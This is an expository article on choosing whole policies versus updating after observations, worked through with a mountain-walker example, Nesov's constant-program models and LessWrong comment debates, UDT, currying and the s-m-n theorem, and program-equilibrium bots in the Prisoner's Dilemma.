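# Choosing one program for all observations instead of deciding after each one

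## Observations, policies and programs

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and what it wants. Game theory adds other agents whose choices also affect the result. In both fields the agent usually learns something before it acts, as a card player looks at her hand before she bids. Theorists describe the agent either as making a new decision each time it learns something, or as making one decision beforehand that covers everything it might learn and then carrying it out. Game theorists have used the second description since at least the 1940s, and in 2010 contributors to LessWrong, an online forum about rationality, reformulated it in terms of computer programs.

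### A case with two observations

A walker in a mountain hut must choose between two paths down. The high path is splendid on a clear day and miserable in a storm. The low path is acceptable in any weather. Before she leaves, she hears a radio forecast, either "good" or "bad", which is right four times out of five.

The walker has two possible *actions*, taking the high path or taking the low path. Her *observation* is the information she gets before she acts, here the forecast. The weather on the ridge is not an observation, because she learns it only after choosing a path. She starts with *prior probabilities*, which she assigns before she observes anything, and *utilities*, numbers that measure how much each outcome is worth to her.

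| Weather | Forecast | Prior probability | Utility of high path | Utility of low path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear | "good" | 0.5 | 12 | 6 |
| stormy | "good" | 0.1 | 0 | 6 |
| clear | "bad" | 0.1 | 12 | 6 |
| stormy | "bad" | 0.3 | 0 | 6 |

The *expected utility* of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. According to *Representation of Games*, a chapter of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, multiplying all payoffs by the same positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, does not change the agent's preferences. The walker could therefore use 2, 1 and 0 instead of 12, 6 and 0.

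*Updating* means replacing the prior probabilities with probabilities conditional on the observation. Suppose the forecast is "good". Two rows of the table remain possible, with prior probabilities 0.5 and 0.1. Dividing each by their sum, 0.6, gives 5/6 for clear weather and 1/6 for a storm. The high path now has an expected utility of 5/6 × 12 = 10, compared with 6 for the low path. If the forecast is "bad", the remaining rows have prior probabilities 0.1 and 0.3, so the probability of clear weather is 1/4. The high path then has an expected utility of 3, and the low path still has 6.

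Osborne (2005), in *Strategic and extensive games*, describes the procedure in general terms. The agent receives a signal that depends on which of the possible states is the actual one. She then drops every state that would have produced a different signal and rescales the probabilities of the rest by Bayes' law. In Osborne's example, three states have prior probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the first two produce the same signal. An agent who receives that signal assigns those two states probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. In the walker's case, the states are the four rows of the table.

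A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every possible observation. The walker has four of them:

- take the high path whatever the forecast;
- take the low path whatever the forecast;
- follow the forecast (high on "good", low on "bad");
- defy the forecast (low on "good", high on "bad").

Game theorists call a policy a *strategy* and require it to cover every situation in which the player might have to move, even those that the player's own earlier moves rule out. In an example from Osborne, a player first chooses W or X. Choosing X ends the game, while choosing W may lead to a second choice, between Y and Z. The player still has four strategies, because "X, then Y" counts as different from "X, then Z".

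The number of policies is easy to work out. With two actions and two observations there are two possibilities for the first observation and, for each of these, two for the second, which makes four. In general,

number of policies = (number of actions)^(number of observations).

If the available actions differ between observations, the number of policies is the product of the number of actions available after each one. This number grows quickly as the possible observations increase. A walker who might hear any of ten forecasts would have 2^10 = 1,024 policies for choosing between the same two paths.

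For an agent that acts more than once, the observation has to include the past. *The Agent Function*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, describes an agent most generally as a function from its history (everything it has perceived so far and its own earlier commands) to its next command. The textbook's example is a program that buys toilet paper for a household. If the price is more than 10% below its 20-day average and the household has fewer than 60 rolls, the program orders 48. Otherwise, it orders 12 if the stock is below 12, and none if it isn't. This program is a policy whose observation is a stretch of price history together with the current stock. According to the textbook, a real controller has access only to the part of its history that it has stored. Where memory matters, the observation is therefore the whole *remembered*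 history.

### The same case as a tree and as a table

One can draw the walker's problem as a tree, to be read from left to right:

```
chance ─┬─ 0.5 ── clear,  "good"  [G] ── high: 12 / low: 6
        ├─ 0.1 ── stormy, "good"  [G] ── high:  0 / low: 6
        ├─ 0.1 ── clear,  "bad"   [B] ── high: 12 / low: 6
        └─ 0.3 ── stormy, "bad"   [B] ── high:  0 / low: 6
```

Chance moves first, and game theorists treat it as a fictional player, Nature, who has no payoffs and takes each branch with a fixed probability. The walker then moves at one of four points. She has heard "good" at both points marked G and "bad" at both points marked B, so she cannot distinguish the two points in either pair. A group of points that the player cannot distinguish is an *information set*, and each of the walker's two information sets corresponds to one observation. A strategy must prescribe the same move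 throughout an information set. Without this restriction, there would be 2^4 = 16 ways to assign paths to the four points, and twelve of them would require the walker to respond to weather she has not yet seen.

A tree of this kind, with its information sets and payoffs, is the *extensive form* of the problem. The *normal form* leaves out the tree and keeps only the policies and what each of them yields:

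| Policy | On "good" | On "bad" | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| always high | high | high | 7.2 |
| always low | low | low | 6.0 |
| follow the forecast | high | low | 8.4 |
| defy the forecast | low | high | 4.8 |

Each figure in the last column is an average over all four branches, weighted by their prior probabilities. For following the forecast, it is 0.5 × 12 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.4 × 6 = 8.4. This calculation involves no updating, but the best policy prescribes the same paths that the walker chose by updating. The two methods agree only under certain conditions. With a second player, the table would have one column for each of that player's strategies, and each cell would show both players' payoffs.

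The two forms go back to von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944, reissued in 2007), which presented the step to strategies as the "final simplification" of the description of a game. Harold Kuhn developed the extensive form further in the early 1950s. In an introduction for general readers, the mathematician H. Frederic Bohnenblust explained the simplification by imagining a book that lists every strategy open to a player, one to a page. The player chooses a page and lets a deputy or a machine play the game by the instructions on it. Choosing the page is the player's only deliberate move. An umpire who has every player's page number can work out the rest without the players in the room.

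Chance moves can also be replaced with their expected values. For example, a die roll that pays 2 dollars on a one or a two and 5 dollars otherwise is worth 4 dollars. Bohnenblust admitted that the reduction is simple only in theory, since even ordinary parlour games have a very large number of strategies.

Many trees can give the same table, though each tree gives only one, apart from the choice of labels. For example, a tree in which the walker picks one of the four policies the evening before, and chance then settles the weather and the forecast, would give the same table as the one above. Game theorists disagree about whether the difference between such trees matters. *The normal form is not sufficient* (2001) argues that it does, and describes the traditional view as being that the normal form contains everything needed to solve the game. The traditional defence, which the game theorist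 Roger Myerson attributes to von Neumann and Morgenstern, is that one can assume without loss of generality that all players form their plans at the start, simultaneously and independently.

### Programs that take no input

A policy translates directly into a computer program. This one follows the forecast:

```
def walk(forecast):
    return "high" if forecast == "good" else "low"
```

The word in brackets is a *parameter*, a blank that whoever runs the program has to fill in. A *constant program* has no parameters, so its output depends only on its code. For example, a program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to 100 always returns 5,050.

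In *What a reduction of "could" could look like* (2010), Vladimir Slepnev proposed modeling a decision problem with two constant programs. One, agent(), returns a number that stands for an action. The other, world(), is a *world program*, which models the entire situation, including the agent, and returns the payoff.

Slepnev's example was Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle of decision theory. An agent faces a transparent box that contains 1,000 dollars and an opaque box that contains either 1,000,000 dollars or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A highly reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. Two plausible arguments give conflicting answers. The contents of the boxes are already fixed, so taking both seems to bring an extra 1,000 dollars whether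 or not the million is there. But because the predictor is so reliable, agents who take only the opaque box can expect to get 1,000,000 dollars, while those who take both can expect only 1,000.

The program below makes the predictor infallible. In it, 1 means taking only the opaque box and 2 means taking both boxes. The transparent box is box1, and the opaque box is box2.

```
def world():
    box1 = 1000
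    box2 = 0 if agent() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

The program calls agent() twice. The first call is the prediction, which determines what goes into the opaque box. The second is the agent's choice, which determines what the agent takes. Both calls run the same code, so they return the same number. If that number is 1, world() returns 1,000,000, and if it is 2, world() returns 1,000. Whatever code agent() contains, world() cannot return 1,001,000, because that would require the first call to return 1 and the second to return 2.

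It is natural to ask what there is in the program for an agent to vary. In an ordinary optimisation problem the formula itself supplies the answer: the payoff is f(x), and the task is to find the best x. Here there is no x. Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, considered the reply that the places where world() calls agent() amount to a hidden parameter, and rejected it. One can replace each call by the code of agent(), and since agent() has no parameter either, no blank remains. Suppose, to take the simplest case, that the code of agent() is just "return 1". The substitution then gives

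```
def world():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if 1 == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if 1 == 2 else 0)
```

which is a roundabout way of writing 1,000,000. A more elaborate agent would make the text longer without making any part of it free.

Nesov also tried putting a parameter back. His variant world3(action) receives the agent's action as a parameter, while the prediction comes from a separate program, agent2(), whose code may differ greatly from that of agent() but which always returns the same number. If the parameter is varied while the prediction is held fixed, taking both boxes looks better by 1,000 each time. It yields 1,001,000 instead of 1,000,000 when the prediction is 1, and 1,000 instead of 0 when the prediction is 2. But the sums 1,001,000 and 0 require the two programs to return different numbers, which they never do. Nesov's remedy was to substitute agent() for the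 parameter, ignore where it was inserted, and work out from the resulting constant program everything that depends on the agent's decision. This leaves the question of how an agent can control a program whose code already determines its output. Slepnev answered it with an agent that searches for proofs of statements such as "if agent() returns 1, then world() returns 1,000,000".

The walker's case also fits into a world program, once agent() takes the forecast as a parameter. Chance needs no random numbers, because the program can go through the four states and add up the payoffs by weight:

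```
def world():
    return (0.5 * pay("clear",  agent("good"))
          + 0.1 * pay("stormy", agent("good"))
          + 0.1 * pay("clear",  agent("bad"))
          + 0.3 * pay("stormy", agent("bad")))
```

Here pay() looks up the utility of a path in a given kind of weather. Replacing agent() with walk() gives 8.4, as in the table of policies. The agent's program now has a parameter, but world() is still constant because it supplies every forecast itself.

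### Two descriptions of an agent

Let ω be a state, P(ω) its prior probability, o(ω) the observation the agent receives in that state, and u(a, ω) the utility of action a there. There are two ways to describe an agent whose behaviour depends on its observations.

In *act-by-act choice* the agent waits for an observation o, updates on it, and picks the action a that makes

Σ P(ω | o) · u(a, ω)

as large as possible, where the sum runs over all states. The walker hears the forecast first and then compares two paths.

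In *whole-policy choice* the agent picks, by its prior probabilities, the policy π that makes

Σ P(ω) · u(π(o(ω)), ω)

as large as possible, and afterwards does whatever π prescribes for the observation that comes. Where a predictor is at work, the payoff may depend on more of the policy than the one action taken, and u(π, ω) has to replace u(π(o(ω)), ω). The walker compares four policies before she turns on the radio. The policy she settles on is a program with the forecast as its parameter, but she selects it without any forecast to go on.

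## One unconditional choice of a conditional program

The agent() in Nesov's post *Controlling Constant Programs* takes no input, but the walker's program needs a forecast. Readers asked about inputs within hours after the post went up on 5 September 2010, and the idea of choosing a program with parameters comes from the comments that followed.

### The exchange in the comments

The commenter Perplexed asked whether world() might pass parameters to agent(). In a game between two players with slightly different payoffs, a parameter could indicate which player agent() was acting for. It could also be a random number, letting the agent play a *mixed strategy*, which picks among actions by chance.

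Nesov replied the next day that such extensions were possible but beside the point of the model. He thought it unnatural to represent different players by the same agent program. He added that the model did not include observations, but that the agent could produce "a program with parameters" as its decision instead of a constant.

Another commenter, Will Sawin, pointed out that inputs can also carry what the agent learns through its senses. He called this extension "extremely natural", because an agent will make different choices after different sensory experiences. Nesov answered that one can see such an agent "as unconditionally making a single conditional choice". The agent chooses the same program whatever it observes, and that program's output depends on the observation.

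Nesov also offered a variant in which the choice is a constructor that builds new agents, each of which makes further choices, again without parameters. Sawin had granted that the parameter could be dropped by using a different agent function for each experience. He closed the exchange by saying that the formulations seemed to lead to the same results and that he was not sure which was the most elegant. Nobody in the exchange wrote out the formulations or proved that they agree, but the walker's case is small enough to do both.

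### Four ways to write the walker's agent

The walker's world program becomes shorter if one adds up the two terms that share a forecast. The table gives the result for each forecast and path, still weighted by the prior probabilities:

| Forecast | High path | Low path |
|---|---|---|
| "good" | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| "bad" | 1.2 | 2.4 |

For example, the entry 6.0 is 0.5 × 12 + 0.1 × 0. Let score(forecast, path) be the table entry for that forecast and path. The expected utility of a policy is the sum of two entries, one from each row. Following the forecast gives 6.0 + 2.4 = 8.4, as before.

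**(a) The agent takes the observation and returns an action.** This is the form that Sawin had in mind.

```
def agent(o):
    return "high" if o == "good" else "low"

def world():
    return score("good", agent("good")) + score("bad", agent("bad"))
```

**(b) The agent takes nothing and returns a program, which the world then runs on the observation.** This is Nesov's single conditional choice.

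```
def agent():
    def f(o):
        return "high" if o == "good" else "low"
    return f

def world():
    f = agent()
    return score("good", f("good")) + score("bad", f("bad"))
```

**(c) Each observation has its own constant program.** The forecast no longer appears as an input anywhere, because it determines which program runs.

```
def agent_1(): return "high"      # runs after "good"
def agent_2(): return "low"       # runs after "bad"

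def world():
    return score("good", agent_1()) + score("bad", agent_2())
```

**(d) A constructor turns each observation into a new agent.** The new agent takes no input, because the observation is already part of it.

```
def construct(o):
    def new_agent():
        return "high" if o == "good" else "low"
    return new_agent

def world():
    return (score("good", construct("good")())
          + score("bad",  construct("bad")()))
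```

The second pair of brackets in `construct("good")()` runs the agent that the constructor has built. In Nesov's version, an agent without inputs outputs the constructor, which adds an outer layer. The new agents in his version may also deliberate further, whereas the one above only looks up its answer.

### Translating one form into another

Four short steps lead from (a) through (b), (d) and (c) back to (a). The subscripts below only keep the versions apart.

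```
# from (a) to (b): return the program without running it
def agent_b():
    return agent_a

# from (b) to (d): store the observation for later use
def construct(o):
    def new_agent():
        return agent_b()(o)
    return new_agent

# from (d) to (c): build one agent per observation
agent_1 = construct("good")
agent_2 = construct("bad")

# from (c) to (a): use the observation to pick the program
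def agent_a2(o):
    return agent_1() if o == "good" else agent_2()
```

Tracing a call through the steps confirms the result. Running agent_a2("good") runs agent_1(), which is construct("good")(). That call runs agent_b()("good"), which is agent_a("good"). The same holds for "bad", so agent_a2 returns the same action as agent_a on each observation. None of the steps depends on what is inside agent_a, so this holds for all four of the walker's policies. Since the steps form a circle, continuing around it converts any form into any other.

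The round trip preserves the table of behaviour but not the text of the program. That difference may matter if another player can read the agent's code.

Form (c) also has a limitation that doesn't appear with only two observations. If an observation can be any whole number, there is one constant program for each number, which just returns "high" or "low". But some infinite tables of actions follow no rule that a computer could carry out. For such a table, no single program agent(o) reproduces all the separate agents, even though each of them exists. The last step of the circle works for a finite list of observations, or for an infinite one if some program can generate the agents in order. The constructor in (d) is such a program.

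### Currying and the s-m-n theorem

The general operation behind these steps is *currying*, which takes its name from the logician Haskell Curry. It turns a function of two inputs into a function of the first input that returns a function of the second:

curry(g)(x)(y) = g(x, y).

Suppose the walker may also use a coin toss, much like Perplexed's random numbers. She takes the high path after a good forecast and tosses the coin to choose a path after a bad one.

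```
def walk2(forecast, coin):
    if forecast == "good":
        return "high"
    return "high" if coin == "heads" else "low"
```

If we curry this function and give it only the forecast "bad", we get a function of the coin that returns "high" on heads and "low" on tails. If we give it "good", we get a function that returns "high" either way. Currying loses no information. Two forecasts and two sides of the coin make four combinations, so there are 2^4 = 16 functions of both inputs. After currying, there are four possible functions of the coin for each of the two forecasts, which again gives 4^2 = 16.

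Forms (b) and (d) are extreme cases of currying. In (b) the first input is missing, so agent() takes no arguments and returns a function of the observation. In (d) the second input is missing, so construct(o) takes the observation and returns a function that takes no arguments.

Currying concerns functions, which mathematicians can treat as completed tables, even infinite ones. An agent that outputs a program must produce a finite piece of code, and Stephen Kleene's *s-m-n theorem* guarantees that it can. The theorem belongs to the theory of recursive functions, whose foundations go back to the 1930s according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions*.

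To state it, give every program in some language a number, and write φ_p for the function that program number p computes. As the encyclopedia article *Smn theorem* presents it, for any m and n greater than 0 there is a computable function s such that, for every program p and all inputs,

φ_{s(p, x₁, …, x_m)}(y₁, …, y_n) ≃ φ_p(x₁, …, x_m, y₁, …, y_n).

Here m is the number of fixed inputs and n is the number left open. The sign ≃ means that both sides return the same value or that neither returns a value, as when a program runs forever. Because s is computable, a single mechanical procedure works for every program and every choice of the fixed inputs.

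In practice the procedure is a small edit. Fixing the forecast in walk2 at "bad" removes one parameter from the first line and adds an assignment below it:

```
def walk2_bad(coin):
    forecast = "bad"
    if forecast == "good":
        return "high"
    return "high" if coin == "heads" else "low"
```

Anyone could make this edit without understanding what the program does. The edit does not involve running the program, so it takes no longer if the program would run forever. Fixing the coin as well gives a constant program. The theorem as stated requires at least one open input, but one can always leave in a dummy input that the program ignores.

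The theorem covers only turning a program with a parameter into a new program without it. Getting an action from the code that agent() returns in (b) requires an *interpreter*, a program that takes another program's code and an input and runs the code on the input. An interpreter can be written in any general-purpose programming language.

A second discussion in the comments was about the same operation. Perplexed had described the source code of world() as an implicit parameter of agent(), and the commenter Drahflow proposed making it explicit by writing agent('source of world'). Nesov objected that the agent takes no parameters and simply knows the world program. Drahflow saw no difference except that the version with a parameter is more general, and Nesov agreed "in a sense".

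By the s-m-n theorem, fixing some of a program's inputs gives a program that takes only the remaining inputs. Take a general planner with two inputs, the source code of a world program and an observation. Fixing the source code gives an agent(o) for that particular world, and fixing both inputs gives a constant program. Nesov's reservation was that an agent may know facts about the world program that it would not have time to work out from the source code. Those facts would have to be a further fixed input.

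### The translation does not select a policy

Each of the walker's four policies can be written in all four forms, and world() returns the same payoff for a given policy whichever form it takes. To that extent, Sawin's impression that the formulations lead to the same results is correct, as long as the payoff depends only on what the programs return and not on their text or running time.

The agent still needs a *decision rule* to choose between following the forecast and defying it, because the translation favours neither. It can combine any of the forms (a) to (d) with many different rules. A very cautious walker might judge each path by its worst possible outcome. The high path can be worth 0 after either forecast and the low path is always worth 6, so she would always take the low path. A walker who maximises expected utility would follow the forecast.

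It is tempting to identify form (a) with act-by-act choice, since the observation arrives before the agent returns anything, and form (b) with whole-policy choice. The code does not bear this out. The following agent has form (a):

```
def agent(o):
    f = best_policy()      # compares all four policies by the prior
    return f(o)
```

It receives the forecast at the start but makes no use of it until the last line, when it has already selected a policy. This is whole-policy choice. The next agent has form (b):

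```
def agent():
    def f(o):
        return best_action(o)   # updates on o, then compares two paths
    return f
```

An agent that returns its program before there is any forecast still behaves like an act-by-act chooser if that program updates on the forecast and then compares the two paths. Nesov's phrase "unconditionally making a single conditional choice" therefore covers how the agent chooses the program as well as the program's form. The agent must compare whole programs by a standard that does not change with the observation.

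*Updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Nesov's post builds on, shows the same gap between form and rule. Wei Dai proposed it in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai's agent receives an input X, estimates for each possible output Y how the programs that make up the world would run if it returned Y, and returns the output with the highest expected utility. The procedure has form (a) when seen from outside, but Dai noted that it contains no explicit Bayesian updating, so the input does not change the agent's probabilities as the forecast changed the walker's.

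*Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) sets out this version, UDT1, and Dai's improvement, UDT1.1. Both take an input and return an output. A UDT1 agent compares single outputs, while a UDT1.1 agent compares policies, which are complete mappings from inputs to outputs. The UDT1.1 agent then returns the output that the best policy assigns to the input it has received.

Older decision theories leave the same choice open. *Causal decision theory* evaluates an action by what it would bring about, and *evidential decision theory* by what one should expect on learning that the agent had taken it. Both usually deal with a single decision. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) extends them to an agent that alternates between acting and observing. It gives one natural extension of the causal theory but two of the evidential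 theory, because an evidential agent can treat either its next action or its whole policy as the evidence. This difference suggests that adding observations to a theory is more than a change of notation.

Constant programs do not by themselves distinguish causal from updateless theories either. The March 2012 post *Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs* tried to define the difference inside Nesov's framework by dividing the agent's reasoning into modules. One module tries to evaluate a program without parameters in a limited number of steps, and another searches for proofs that two programs return the same value because their code is similar in structure. On this approach, the theories differ in how the agent reasons about the programs, and both kinds of agent can face the same world().

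### Whether an observation is a reason for a choice

Sawin and Nesov also disagreed about what observations do. Nesov held that observations affect how a plan plays out, and may affect which parts of it the agent prepares first, but are not criteria for making decisions. Sawin held that the agent chooses differently after different experiences because those experiences "imply something about how you control the world program".

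The walker's world program makes both positions concrete. It returns

score("good", f("good")) + score("bad", f("bad")).

Suppose the forecast is "good". On Sawin's view, the walker has learned that her present action determines the first term and has no effect on the second. That seems a good reason to consider only the first term and take the high path, because 6.0 is more than 3.6. On Nesov's view, the standard is still the whole sum, as it was before she turned on the radio. The forecast determines which line of f she now carries out. If she had left the hut without completing her plan, it could also determine what she works on first. With little time, she would do well to work out her answer to "good" before her answer to "bad".

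Nesov put the point more strongly when he doubted that an agent can obtain "proper information about the world through observation" at all. By "world" he meant the world program, which contains both the clear and the stormy states with their weights. No forecast changes that program. The walker does learn about the world in the everyday sense, since a good forecast raises her probability of clear weather from 0.6 to 5/6. Elsewhere in the comments, Sawin similarly described the prior as part of the agent rather than something it receives.

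Perplexed concluded that world() must then contain the agent's beliefs, its preferences and its communication with others, leaving very little in agent(), and suggested renaming agent() to choice() or decision(). This fits ordinary usage. *Agents Situated in Environments*, from the same textbook as the toilet-paper program, describes an agent as a combination of perception, reasoning and acting, and uses "world" to mean the agent together with its environment. Nesov replied that world() is part of agent(), and that in his next post it would turn into the agent's preference. That would help explain why he thought the agent could learn nothing about world() from observation, since a forecast is not evidence about what the agent is trying to achieve.

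He allowed two exceptions. People do not know exactly what they want, so they can learn about their own preferences from experience. A formal agent can also reduce its *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about what follows from things it already knows, such as the output of a program whose code it has but has not run.

The position also assumes that the world program already includes every state the agent might turn out to be in, a limitation that Nesov did not discuss. If the walker never considered that the high path might be closed, the sum has no term for a closed path, and her program cannot handle a closure notice at the trailhead. She would have to revise the world program itself, and an account on which observations only select a line of a finished plan does not explain how.

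As long as the two terms of the sum are independent of each other, the disagreement makes no difference to what the walker does. Whichever path makes the first term largest also belongs to the policy that makes the sum largest. An example that came up in the same comments in June 2011 does not have this structure. In *Parfit's hitchhiker*, a driver finds someone stranded in the desert and will take him to town only if he is going to pay once he gets there. Sawin sketched a world program in which f maps "picks you up" and "doesn't pick you up" to "pay" or "don't pay":

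```
def world():
    if f("picks you up") == "pay":
        return 10000
    else:
        return 0
```

Here the program runs f on "picks you up" before the driver has picked anyone up, and if the answer is "don't pay", he never does. Sawin concluded that Nesov's proof-searching agent does not fail in this case, because an agent that does not update cannot use what it observes as a premise in its proofs. It can only compare programs, and a program that pays is worth 10,000 while one that refuses is worth 0. Sawin had first worried that an agent that has reached town could use that fact to prove that it is safe whatever it does, and so keep its money.

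## Whether the thing chosen is code or behaviour

An agent that compares programs could be comparing pieces of code, or it could be comparing the behaviour that the code produces. These differ, because two differently written programs can behave alike. Here are two ways to write the walker's rule of following the forecast:

```
def walk(forecast):
    return "high" if forecast == "good" else "low"

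def walk_by_length(forecast):
    return "high" if len(forecast) == 4 else "low"
```

The program walk_by_length counts letters. "Good" has four and "bad" has three, so it returns "high" on "good" and "low" on "bad", as walk does. A *function*, in the mathematical sense, is a table of inputs and outputs, so the two programs compute the same function if these are the only inputs. If the radio could also announce "fair", walk would return "low" and walk_by_length would return "high".

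A policy is a function in this sense. Whether the agent must also consider its code depends on what else the world program contains. The walker's world program runs her program on each forecast and uses only the answers, so replacing walk with walk_by_length leaves her expected utility at 8.4. Any other rewrite that keeps the same table would also leave it unchanged.

A reader of Slepnev's 2010 post suggested that a function captures an agent's preferences better than a program like world() does, since many programs compute the same function. Nesov disagreed, because a program without parameters defines a single constant, and how the program defines it matters to the agent. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that knew only the number 1,000,000 could not tell how the payoff depends on its choice. The reader also pointed out that an agent with limited resources may be able to prove something about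 one version of a program but not about another.

### Players who read each other's code

The code of the agent matters too if other players can read it. The standard example is a version of the *Prisoner's Dilemma*, in which two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D). In the version in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), a player who defects instead of cooperating gains 1 unit and costs the other player 2. Each cell shows the row player's payoff first:

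| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives a player a payoff 1 higher than cooperating, whatever the other player does. Mutual defection is therefore the only *Nash equilibrium* (a pair of choices where neither player gains by changing only their own choice), although both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which players submit programs instead of actions. Each program receives the other's text and returns C or D. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) defines a *program equilibrium* as a Nash equilibrium of the larger game in which players choose programs. Each player chooses one program unconditionally, and that program takes an observation, the opponent's code, as its parameter.

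Tennenholtz's cooperating program, often called CliqueBot, compares texts:

```
def clique(opponent_text):
    return "C" if opponent_text == MY_TEXT else "D"
```

MY_TEXT stands for the complete text of the program clique. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) assumes that each program has direct access to its own text, but adds that the same results follow without this assumption if each program is written as a *quine*, a program that can reproduce its own source code.

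If both players submit clique, each program finds an exact copy of itself and cooperates, so both players get 2. If one player submits any other text, the remaining clique defects against it, and the deviating player gets at most 1. Neither player gains by deviating, so the pair is a program equilibrium. Two programs that always defect also form one, as Duclaux and colleagues point out, so reading code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

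The idea is older than its name. According to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), the same program appears in work by McAfee (1984), Howard (1988), Rubinstein (1998) and Tennenholtz. In *Program equilibrium* (2013), van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge credit Howard with introducing the concept and Tennenholtz with formalising it further.

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem* shows how fragile this cooperation is. If one player adds an irrelevant comment to the program, the two copies no longer match, so both defect and each player gets 1.

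It would be natural to conclude that two programs with the same behaviour have fared differently. Strictly, though, the comment has changed the behaviour. The original cooperates only with the original text, and the commented copy only with the commented text, so they are different functions of the opponent's text. The following program, here called fan, is a cleaner case:

```
def fan(opponent_text):
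    return "C" if opponent_text == CLIQUE_TEXT else "D"
```

CLIQUE_TEXT is the text of clique. Both fan and clique cooperate with that text and defect against every other, so they compute exactly the same function. Yet their results against clique differ:

| Program submitted against clique | Its action | Action of clique | Its payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| clique | C | C | 2 |
| clique with an added comment | D | D | 1 |
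| always defect | D | D | 1 |
| fan | C | D | 0 |

A player who knew only the function would not know whether to expect 2 or 0, so in this game the player has to choose the program's code.

Clique does not cooperate with every program that behaves as it does, because no program can decide for every pair of programs whether they compute the same function. It compares the programs' texts instead, which is a simple mechanical task.

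A program can still respond to behaviour in a more limited way. Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) proposed a program that responds to what the opponent does instead of requiring an exact copy. According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), the program cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the opponent and cooperates if and only if the simulated opponent does.

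When two such programs meet with ε = 0.1, the first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first, and so on. Each program in the chain has a 0.1 chance of cooperating without simulating, which ends the chain, so ten programs run on average. Every earlier program then cooperates too, and both players get 2. A program that always defects gets 3 against such a program with probability 0.1 and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1.2. Clique and fan also average 1.2, since both defect against any text other than that of clique. The difference in their texts, which changed the payoff by 2 units against clique, has no effect here.

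Programs that search for proofs are an intermediate case. Duclaux and colleagues discuss DupocBot, which defects unless it finds a proof, within a length limit, that its opponent will cooperate. It can cooperate with programs whose code is quite unlike its own. But if someone rewrites a cooperative opponent so that the shortest proof of its cooperation exceeds the limit, DupocBot defects, even though the opponent's behaviour is unchanged.

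The formal version of UDT1.1 has no place for such differences. For every mapping f from inputs to outputs, McAllister's write-up computes

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E),

where E describes how all the world programs run, U(E) is the utility of their running that way, and M(f, E) is the probability that they do so if the agent implements f. Two texts that compute the same f get the same score. This does no harm to an agent whose own text is settled and which asks only what that text should return. But a player in Tennenholtz's game has to decide which text to submit. To apply the formula there, one has to treat the submitted text as the agent's output.

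### The dispute over interactive strategies

Nesov had a different objection to mappings, which does not depend on anyone reading the agent's code. In a LessWrong post about how to picture an updateless agent's reasoning, McAllister had described a strategy as a function f from a set X of inputs to a set Y of outputs. Nesov commented that this was inaccurate because a strategy can be interactive, meaning that the environment can prepare a new input that depends on the agent's previous output. He compared this to the lambda calculus, a formal language in which any program can take any other as its input, and concluded that the agent's strategy is "specified by a program".

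Computer scientists recognise the contrast. *Making Concurrency Functional* (Winskel, 2022) distinguishes a functional paradigm, in which computation goes from input to output, from an interactive one, in which computation reacts to its environment as it runs.

McAllister replied that the right function could capture interaction too, perhaps as an enormous lookup table. Nesov denied that a single mapping could do this. Wei Dai then pointed out that in both versions of UDT, the input includes all the agent's memories and its current perceptions. Nesov accepted that this works.

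A two-round version of the walker's problem shows why Dai's remark matters. After the forecast, the walker may telephone either the ridge hut or the valley hut and ask about the clouds. The hut answers "clear" or "cloudy", and the answer may depend on which hut she called. She then chooses a path. Suppose she plans to call the ridge hut after a good forecast and the valley hut after a bad one, and to take the high path only if the forecast was good and the answer is "clear":

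| Remembered history | Next action |
|---|---|
| "good" | call ridge hut |
| "bad" | call valley hut |
| "good", called ridge hut, "clear" | high path |
| "good", called ridge hut, "cloudy" | low path |
| "bad", called valley hut, "clear" | low path |
| "bad", called valley hut, "cloudy" | low path |

If her input were only the latest message, no function could represent this plan. The function would have to return the same path every time the message was "clear", but she takes the high path after one "clear" and the low path after the other. If her input is the whole history, a function can represent the plan because the two cases are different inputs.

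The influence of her call on the answer does not have to appear in f at all. It belongs in the world program:

```
def world():
    total = 0
    for weight, weather, forecast in states:
        call   = f([forecast])
        answer = ask(call, weather)
        path   = f([forecast, call, answer])
        total += weight * pay(weather, path)
    return total
```

The world program runs f, uses the result to prepare the next input, and runs f again. This is the exchange that Nesov described.

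An interactive program can be translated into a function of the history, and back, for any number of rounds if the agent always answers and uses no randomness. The function's output for a given history is whatever the program sends next after receiving that history's messages in order. The reverse translation is a program that keeps a list of everything received and sent so far and uses the function to look up the next output. McAllister was therefore right that a function is enough, given Dai's definition of the input. Nesov was also right that a function of only the latest message is not enough.

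Nesov still doubted that separating inputs from outputs was useful once both could be anything. The agent could instead produce the whole strategy as its only decision and leave open how to interpret it. He then saw that the separation has the advantage of letting the agent concentrate on the output it needs now.

McAllister himself also noted that there may be no best mapping, because an agent that cannot put a limit on its future memory has infinitely many possible histories, and so infinitely many mappings to compare. Nesov answered that UDT defines what makes a decision optimal but is not a method for computing it. His example was an agent asked to define as large a natural number as it can. No answer is best, though an agent with more resources can give a better one.

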